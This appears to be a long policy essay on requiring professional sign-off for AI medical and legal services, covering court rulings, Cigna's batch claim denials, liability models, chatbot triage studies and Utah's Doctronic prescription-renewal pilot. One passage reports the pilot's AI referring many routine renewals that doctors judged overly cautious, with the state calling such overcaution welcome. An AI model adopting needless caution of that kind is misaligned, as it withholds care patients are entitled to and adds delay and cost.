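A professional can be involved without taking on these duties. *In our state, advanced practice nurses must have a collaborative practice agreement*, an official answer to a question about Medicaid payments, states that a doctor who personally supervises a service accepts professional responsibility and legal liability for it. But a doctor who only reviews a percentage of a nurse's charts every two weeks does not appear to accept responsibility for each service. A law that requires a doctor's "involvement" in an AI service could likewise fail to make the doctor responsible for it.

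### Confidentiality

Professionals must keep what their clients tell them confidential. Some conversations are also privileged, which means a court generally can't force anyone to reveal them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts and extended it to licensed social workers. The Court reasoned that people will not speak openly to a therapist if their words may come out in a lawsuit.

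Conversations with a chatbot have much weaker protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare notes on his defence, which he later sent to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could see the notes because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic did not promise confidentiality in its privacy policy, and the lawyers had not told their client to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had.

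The same month, another federal court protected a woman's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). She was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company wanted to see what she had asked the chatbot. The judge refused the company's request under the work-product rule, which shields material that people prepare for a lawsuit and can cover people who represent themselves. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing her notes to an outsider. The ruling would not help someone who tells a chatbot about a drinking problem when no lawsuit is expected.

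Other people's lawsuits can also expose users' conversations. In 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted. The requirement ended for new conversations after about four months, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Confidentiality is an advantage of involving a professional, but it depends on when the professional gets involved. Heppner's notes did not become privileged when he sent them to his lawyers, so a sign-off rule might leave a client's earlier conversation with an AI system unprotected. Legislators could also protect conversations with certain AI services without adding a professional.

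### Cigna's batches of denials

A system at the American health insurer Cigna shows how little a doctor's signature can involve. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. Software compares each bill with the list and flags mismatches. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches, reportedly without opening the patients' files.

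Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 44 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Another told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to deny 50.

One of the patients was a physician. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for bone pain, and the test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

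Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and never prevents treatment, since the review happens after the treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is certainly much simpler than a modern AI system, but that makes little difference to how much a doctor can check in a second.

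Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that state law already required a competent licensed physician to make such denials and that their insurance plans promised a medical director's review. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because they had not rebutted Cigna's evidence that it did not use the system on their insurance claims. Other legal claims over PxDx went forward, although Courthouse News noted that a judge does not decide at this stage whether the allegations are true.

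The case has moved slowly. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A patient whose claim Cigna denied after a one-second review in early 2022 will wait more than five years to learn whether that review was legal.

### The Hanna firm's lawsuits

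Lawyers can also sign court papers they have barely reviewed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates in 2014 over how it sued people for credit card debts. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), the firm filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia in five years, with 8 to 16 lawyers at any time. The CFPB alleged that software and support staff decided whom to sue, worked out the amounts and drafted the papers. The lawyers mostly checked spelling and grammar, it alleged, and the firm expected them to spend no more than a minute on each suit.

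One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in two years, or about 1,300 a week. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 65 hours a week. The table compares the time per case at the two companies. The figures for the busiest signers assume a 40-hour week spent on nothing else, so they are upper limits.

| Who signed | Basis of the figure | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors, on average | Company documents | 1.2 |
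| A former Cigna doctor | 50 denials in 10 seconds | 0.2 |
| Cigna doctor with 121,000 denials | Two months of full-time work | At most 10 |
| Hanna's lawyers | The firm's alleged expectation | At most 60 |
| Hanna lawyer with 138,000 suits | Two years of full-time work | At most 111 |

The firm strongly denied the allegations, according to the Washington Examiner's *US consumer bureau sues debt-collection law firm*. It asked the court to dismiss the case, but the court refused in July 2015. According to the CFPB's later summary, the court held that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts before they file a suit. The court reasoned that an ordinary person who receives a lawsuit would assume a lawyer had looked at the account and found a valid claim, so the signature was misleading if no lawyer had. The debt collection news site insideARM called this reasoning troubling.

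The case ended with the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016). The firm and its three partners agreed to pay $3.1 million, about $9 for each suit, without admitting or denying the allegations. The order also requires a lawyer to review each suit before filing it. The lawyer must open the person's file in software that records the access, read original documents about the debt, confirm that the debt is not too old or wiped out by bankruptcy, and then certify that the suit complies. These records can prove that a lawyer opened the file, but not that the lawyer thought about it.

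### Why nobody looked

Both employers gained from volume, though neither case shows that the signers earned a fee for each signature. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At those prices, a proper review would have cost more than the denial saved, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors skipped that review.

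Wrong approvals also had few consequences for the signers and their employers. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Most people Hanna sued either never responded or settled. When someone did respond, the firm routinely dropped the case, dismissing more than 40,000 suits this way. People who hired a lawyer were almost four times as likely to have their case dismissed, which suggests that many of the suits would not have held up under careful review.

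These cases are imperfect guides to AI prescribing. Cigna's doctors were not treating the patients whose claims they denied, and Hanna's lawyers were suing the people harmed by their mistakes. A doctor who approves a prescription for their own patient owes that patient a duty of care and has more reason to be careful, but the doctor's employer might still set the same kind of target.

Malpractice liability is meant to correct this, but Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a malpractice claim. Suppose an AI system makes 20 harmful mistakes in 1,000 prescription renewals, each of which costs a patient $10,000. A careful check costs $5 more per renewal than a glance and catches half of the mistakes. Checking every renewal carefully would cost the clinic an extra $5,000 and save its patients $100,000. But if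 only 2 percent of injured patients sue and recover their losses, the clinic itself saves just $2,000, less than the checks cost. Liability alone would justify the careful check only if at least 5 percent of injured patients sued and won.

Doctors may respond to the threat of a lawsuit more than this sum suggests, since being sued is stressful and can damage a career. Insurance weakens that threat, because the insurer pays most awards and often bases premiums more on specialty and location than on how carefully a doctor checks.

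The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage a doctor to agree with the AI system. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in hypothetical malpractice cases. When the AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve participants' judgments of the doctors. A reviewer worried about a jury might therefore approve a conventional recommendation even when the patient needs something else.

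### Who takes the blame

A doctor's approval can reduce a manufacturer's legal risk. Manufacturers normally have to warn users about a product's dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer meets this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient's history and can explain the risks that matter.

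Suppose an AI developer tells clinics that its system sometimes recommends the wrong dose for patients with kidney disease. A doctor approves one of these doses and the patient is injured. If the learned intermediary doctrine applies, the developer can argue that warning the doctor was enough. The patient could still claim that the warning was inadequate or the software badly designed, but not that the developer should have warned them directly. Requiring a doctor's approval would then partly shift liability from the developer to the doctor, though patients might expect to be able to sue both.

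Courts have not settled whether the learned intermediary doctrine covers AI systems, and there are reasons to limit it. New Jersey's supreme court made an exception in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients, because those companies no longer rely on the doctor alone to inform patients. An AI system that interviews patients and explains their treatment has even more direct contact with them, so its developer could easily warn them directly.

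The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the human nearest the machine, even when that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, except that the human protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors rather than on how automation had left them unprepared.

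A later case partly fits the argument. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. But investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not just a scapegoat.

Elish's examples show that this can happen, but they don't establish how often it does. At Cigna and Hanna, the legal consequences fell mainly on the organisations. Patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed their denials, and the CFPB sued the Hanna law firm and its partners. Her argument is strongest where a clinic sets a pace that makes careful review impossible and a contract or statute makes the individual doctor responsible for every output.

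### A model of liability and AI design

Liability could also make AI systems better before any doctor sees their output. Doctors who fear lawsuits over bad AI advice may buy less of it, which gives developers a reason to improve their systems. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) analyses this effect with a mathematical model. The model concerns a US rule against discrimination in the use of clinical algorithms and leaves out malpractice, but the incentives it describes are of wider interest.

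In the model, an AI company first chooses how accurate its system will be for each of two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for example because there is less data about them. The company earns a fee each time a doctor uses the system. For each patient, the doctor decides whether to consult it before choosing between two treatments, only one of which is right. If the system is less accurate for the disadvantaged group, a doctor who follows its wrong advice for one of those patients may have to pay.

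A doctor who is already nearly sure of the right treatment gains little from a second opinion, so the doctor consults the system only in uncertain cases. Let *α* be the doctor's initial probability that the first treatment is right, and *ρ* the system's accuracy. The right treatment is worth *b* to the patient, using the system costs the patient *c*, and the doctor receives *r* for using it. If the doctor cares as much about their own costs and income as about the patient's health, they will consult the system when *α* lies between 1 − *ρ* + *k* and *ρ* − *k*, where

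*k* = [*c* − *r* + (1 − *ρ*)*ℓ*] / *b*

and *ℓ* is the expected liability for following a wrong recommendation.

Suppose *b* is 100, *c* is 10, *r* is 5 and the system is 80 percent accurate. With no liability, the doctor uses the system when *α* is between 0.25 and 0.75. The model assumes all values of *α* are equally likely, so this is half of all cases. A doctor who cared only about the patient would use it in 40 percent of cases, so the payment causes some overuse. Liability of 25 cancels the effect of the payment and brings use down to 40 percent. Liability of 50 reduces use to 30 percent, and some patients who would benefit from the system no longer do.

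The company loses fees when doctors stop using its system, so it may invest in accuracy. If it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 90 percent in this example, doctors would use the system in 60 percent of those patients' cases even with liability of 50. Luan and colleagues therefore find that, under some conditions, more liability first reduces the use of AI for disadvantaged patients and then increases it. Beyond a certain level of liability, the company makes the system equally accurate for both groups, which removes this liability. Doctors may then overuse the system because they are still paid to use it.

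Requiring equal accuracy by law can help or harm patients. The company meets the requirement partly by making the system worse for the advantaged group, since improving it for the other group is expensive. When liability is low, the model gives three possible results, depending on the company's fee per use:

- With a low fee, the requirement can harm disadvantaged patients, because doctors use the system more often although it has barely improved for them. Advantaged patients can gain by avoiding the cost of a system that does little for them.
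- With a middling fee, both groups can lose. The advantaged group's accuracy falls substantially, and the disadvantaged group gets more unnecessary use.
- With a high fee, the disadvantaged group gains because accuracy improves enough, while the advantaged group loses.

These results count only patients' health benefits minus the cost of using the system, leaving out compensation, company profits and doctors' income. In Luan and colleagues' numerical examples, the best level of liability for patients was just below or just above the point at which the company switches to equal accuracy. Finding that point in practice would require information that legislators don't have.

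The model is little help in judging whether liability makes doctors check more carefully. Its doctors always follow the AI system's advice once they consult it, because they would not consult it otherwise. But under a sign-off rule, the doctor has to decide how long to spend on each draft. Luan and colleagues leave doctors' diagnostic effort to future research.

### Could the AI company be liable instead?

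If the aim is to have someone answerable, the AI company is an obvious candidate. It usually has more money than a doctor, can see errors across thousands of patients and can correct the software. Companies already answer for some of what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, and the passenger did not have to show that a licensed professional had approved them.

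For medical and legal advice, however, American law leaves the AI company's duties unsettled. In malpractice cases, courts compare a doctor's conduct with that of a competent doctor, but there is no agreed equivalent for software. Product liability law might apply instead, but courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, but the parties settled before trial. The discrimination rule that Luan and colleagues studied applies to AI developers only if they fall into a category it covers, such as recipients of federal health funding.

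The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, but courts may presume it was when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

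The gap in American law is a reason to be careful about removing the doctor now, because a patient could lose a familiar malpractice claim and gain only an uncertain one against a company. It is a weaker reason to keep the doctor permanently, because states could change the law. A state could make the company liable for advice that falls below a competent professional's standard, require it to carry insurance, and bar it from disclaiming these duties in its terms of service. It could also hold both the company and any professional who reviews the output responsible, so that the company could not escape liability by paying a doctor to sign.

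## How do people fare with AI and no professional?

Malpractice law helps only people who reach a professional. Many people with a worrying symptom or an eviction notice never do. They may wait for an appointment, do nothing, or ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. An intermediary requirement has to be judged partly by what happens to these people.

### Who asks a chatbot, and why

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) put the share at 32 percent over the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found 34 percent in a June survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. A mistake could do the most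 harm in this last group, because someone wrongly reassured may never see the professional who would have corrected it.

Only some of these people use AI instead of a doctor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey in which more than half said they used AI to supplement their health care, before or after seeing a doctor. Of those who had used it in the previous month, 27 percent preferred not to pay for a visit and 14 percent could not afford one. Kikuchi and colleagues also found that graduates and people with high incomes were more likely than others to use chatbots for health, so chatbots are not mainly a last resort for the poor.

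Seeing a doctor can be slow and expensive. The staffing company AMN Healthcare found in 2025 that new patients in 15 large American cities waited an average of 31 days for an appointment, up from 26 days in 2022. Before the Affordable Care Act took full effect, Saloner and colleagues had callers pose as uninsured patients, and clinics quoted them an average of $160 for a first primary care visit. The price is presumably higher now. Lawyers cost more, averaging $260 an hour in the Clio survey. There are no equally solid figures on how many people ask chatbots about the law.

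### Where a restriction sends people

A rule that restricts specialised AI services can push people towards general ones, as Illinois's ban on AI therapy may do. Medical device regulation can also leave general services uncovered, because it depends mainly on what a maker intends its software to do. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but users can describe the same symptoms to it as they would to a program sold for diagnosis.

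Suppose 1,000 people would use a specialised AI service if the law allowed it to work without a professional. The table shows what might happen if the law instead required one and the price rose. All the figures are invented.

| What people do | Number of people | Share harmed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No requirement:** use the specialised service | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| **Requirement:** pay for the service with a professional | 300 | 2% | 6 |
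| **Requirement:** ask a general chatbot | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| **Requirement:** do nothing | 200 | 15% | 30 |

The professional halves the risk for everyone who pays, but the number of people harmed rises from 40 to 86. If 800 people paid, 150 asked a chatbot and 50 did nothing, about 39 would be harmed, slightly fewer than the 40 harmed without the requirement. The result depends on how many people go without a professional and how well they manage. There is little evidence on how many would go without, but several studies have tested how people manage with a chatbot.

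### The Oxford trial

The best-known study is a randomised trial by Bean and co-authors at the University of Oxford. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The language models GPT-4o (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta) and Command R+ (Cohere) identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full text.

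The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through the scenarios, either with one of the models or with whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People who used a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases. They chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in less than 44.2 percent, which was no better than people without AI did.

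The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out facts or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. One person with symptoms of bleeding on the brain mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and got the correct advice to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and got advice to lie down in a dark room.

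In the full set of conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds of the time. That is well below 94.9 percent, but about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. A little under half of the drop from 94.9 percent to the participants' rate therefore occurred because the models did not get the facts they needed, and the rest because people did not pick out or act on the right suggestion.

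A doctor who approved the model's answers would not have fixed either problem. Rest in a dark room is ordinary advice for a migraine, so a reviewer who saw only a "terrible" headache might well have approved it. Somebody needed to ask how quickly the headache came on and whether it was the worst the person had ever had, and then make sure the person understood the answer, neither of which a sign-off rule provides.

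However, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3 percent of cases even when given the full scenario, so most of the errors about what to do next did not come from the participants. A competent reviewer could have caught some of these errors.

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The participants were also acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the script did not cover, but may be too ill or frightened to type carefully. A Chinese trial has compared DeepSeek's newer V3 and R1 models with a search engine among 6,360 lay people. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople Large Language Model Collaboration*, lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

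### Can software ask the questions?

Doctors have long relied on the interview to make a diagnosis. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final one. If this interview required a human, the Oxford result would be a strong argument for keeping a professional at the start of each case.

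*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots. One chatbot let users decide what to mention, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four questioned users before listing possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28 percent more accurate, measured by how often the correct diagnosis was among their top five. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that used the standard questions medical students learn and those that chose their own.

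Breda and colleagues also gave 517 of the conversations to clinicians, whose lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbots'. The clinicians could not ask the patients anything, so this is weak evidence of how they would have done in person. It suggests, however, that asking better questions helps more than having a clinician review the same transcript. Accuracy was judged against the diagnosis that participants said a health care provider had given them. Only 1,228 people reported one, and some of those reports may be wrong.

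Consumer chatbots still often give medical advice before the patient has answered any questions. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four fictional patients whose first messages were short and misspelled. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply recommended home care. One patient reported vomiting and thought it was food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. None of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medicines.

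A short instruction to ask questions before advising cut the number of these conversations from 9 to zero. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. Developers can easily make a chatbot ask questions before it advises, but it may still not ask the one that matters. In Google's trial of sign-off, human interviewers missed more warning signs than the AI system did.

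### Chatbots and emergencies

A chatbot given all the facts can also get triage wrong, misjudging how urgently someone needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or having a relative play down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the emergencies. It also recommended overly urgent care in 65 percent of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

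The system's suicide warnings appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. When family or friends made light of the symptoms, the system's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

Mount Sinai reports that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. That number probably includes everyone who asks ChatGPT health questions, because OpenAI had so far released ChatGPT Health only to a small group of early users, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

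The result for emergencies depends heavily on a few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that only four of the 60 scenarios were unambiguous emergencies: two asthma attacks and two cases of ketoacidosis. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total, and 33 of those were not urgent enough. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, and a doctor who reviewed the cases for Fraile Navarro's team did not agree that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department at once.

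They then gave the four scenarios to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original multiple-choice format, 17 percent of the answers were not urgent enough. When the team rewrote the scenarios as messages a patient might send and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50 percent. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, it was 21 percent.

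Every free answer that counted as an error included advice to see a doctor the same day. Many also included conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The scoring treated this as less urgent than going to hospital immediately. The advice is sensible for a patient who reads it all, takes the measurement and acts on the result, but the Oxford participants often failed to use good suggestions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and neither study followed real patients, so the rate of missed emergencies in ordinary use is still unknown.

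Chatbots' confidence ratings may not show when a human should step in, either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 leading chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases and had them rate their own confidence. They underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, each time with high confidence. A company that passed only the low-confidence cases to a human would have missed all 23.

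People without any tool also make many mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which lay people judged urgency correctly in 47 to 62 percent of cases. The paper also tested a symptom checker built specifically for triage, which was right in 91 percent of cases based on real patients who had previously been triaged wrongly. The two figures come from different cases, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a specialised tool can judge urgency much better than lay people.

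### Eye screening without a doctor

The clearest success for AI without a professional is a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness before a person notices anything wrong. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, to make this diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. A clinic employee photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no result.

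Before the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. It detected 87.2 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the rest. Both results exceeded minimums the researchers had set in advance. An independent centre determined which patients had the disease.

Although the system misses 13 percent of cases, it could find more than specialists would, because many patients with diabetes never go to one. Suppose 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, about the same share as in the trial. The system would find 209 of them and wrongly refer about 71 healthy patients. A perfect specialist who examined only the 60 percent of patients who kept an appointment would find about 144. The specialist would find more than the system only if at least 88 percent of patients turned up.

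Attendance can be far lower than that. In a trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), 164 patients aged 8 to 21 were due for an eye exam. Half were offered the AI test during a visit to their diabetes clinic, and all of them completed it. The clinic referred the other half to an eye specialist, and 22 percent of them completed an exam within six months. Much of this difference must come from testing patients on the spot. A clinic that sent its photographs to a distant specialist might have had just as many completed exams, though patients would have waited for the result.

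The test can also save specialists' time. Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the days on which an eye clinic in Bangladesh would use it. On those days, patients cleared by the test did not need to see the specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 patient visits per specialist hour, about 40 percent more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the test and co-authored all three trials.

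Several features made this system easier to approve than a medical chatbot. It answers a single question, so researchers could measure its error rate before anyone sold it. Its input comes from a camera, so the patient can't leave out an important fact or describe it badly, as the Oxford participants did. It gives one of two instructions. The company also accepts liability for the system's mistakes and carries malpractice insurance, though the FDA did not require this.

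The software checks only for diabetic eye damage, so it won't catch glaucoma that a specialist might notice during the same appointment. A patient it wrongly clears may also go a year without another screening. This risk is tolerable mainly because diabetic eye damage usually progresses slowly.

### People who go to court with a chatbot

No controlled trial seems to have compared how people representing themselves in court do with and without AI. The evidence is mostly individual cases, some successful and some not. NBC News reported in 2025 on Lynn White, a California tenant who lost an eviction case and then used the AI tools ChatGPT and Perplexity in her appeal. She got the eviction overturned and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and overdue rent. But people without lawyers filed many of the invented citations in Charlotin's database. These cases don't show how a typical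 user does, because journalists look for striking successes and the database records only failures.

People also have difficulty judging the advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders and colleagues showed lay people legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. This result suggests that confident, fluent writing can make advice appealing whether or not it is good, though the experiment did not establish that the model's advice was worse.

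The difference between gathering facts and checking answers matters in law too. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help with an eviction notice but doesn't mention that the landlord accepted rent after sending it, which in some places can defeat the landlord's case. A lawyer who only reviews the chatbot's letter may find nothing wrong with it, but one who interviews the tenant would probably ask about recent payments. A reviewer can find an invented citation, however, without talking to the tenant.

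Most defendants in debt cases lose by default, so even an imperfect answer may be an improvement for a debtor who would otherwise not respond to the lawsuit. The answer can still harm them if they admit to a debt they don't owe or leave out a defence that the court won't let them add later.

Upsolve's guide for its volunteers is probably the closest legal counterpart to the eye test. The answers to its set questions show which boxes to tick on a one-page form, so experts could score a few hundred completed forms and measure how often the forms are wrong. New York does not let the volunteers use the guide to advise debtors, but a debtor there can ask a general chatbot which boxes to tick.

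## What has Utah learned from removing the doctor in stages?

Utah waived some of its rules on legal services, whereas New York blocked Upsolve's volunteers. Utah has since waived some of its prescribing rules so that companies can test AI systems on real patients. Doctors check every case at first and fewer as a trial goes on. The oldest trial, run by Doctronic, covers prescription renewals.

### How Doctronic's trial works

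The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks the records of Surescripts, a network that tracks which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

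Otherwise the AI system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any lab tests that were due. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor. Medical Economics reported in January that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal.

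The trial covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and birth control pills, but no controlled substances or injections. Under the agreement, doctors step back in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

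Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later phases differently, with a 10 percent sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. If so, review in the second phase would be much weaker, because doctors would check about 100 of 1,000 cases instead of all of them.

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division also promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI system authorised. Patients keep the right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed striking the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial.

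### The first five months

The state published its first results that month. They work out as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI system recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **AI system referred the case to a doctor** | **280** |
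| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor considered the referral overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 percent. The 91 percent figure is more informative because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also looked at the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some.

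The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other. This is about as good a result as such a comparison can give, but a doctor's opinion is a rough standard. If two doctors differ on about one renewal in eleven, their agreement with the AI system can't show whether it makes a serious mistake once in a thousand.

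The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They questioned 9 percent of the renewals, so they were not simply approving everything, but their employer needs good results to move to the next phase. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an assessment by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, pointed out that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

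Doctors considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But the system could then also approve some of the 193 cases that doctors agreed it should refer.

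In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trial was still in its first phase, although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Almost nine months of the 12-month agreement had passed, though it can be extended once by up to 12 months. The five months of results therefore come entirely from a system in which a doctor approved every renewal. They also don't measure how often those doctors caught the AI system's mistakes, because a doctor who approved everything would agree with its bad recommendations too.

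### What 250 patients can prove

Early in the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is stronger evidence of safety if the trial had already covered many cases.

If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no such harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. When *p* is small, that value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

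| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
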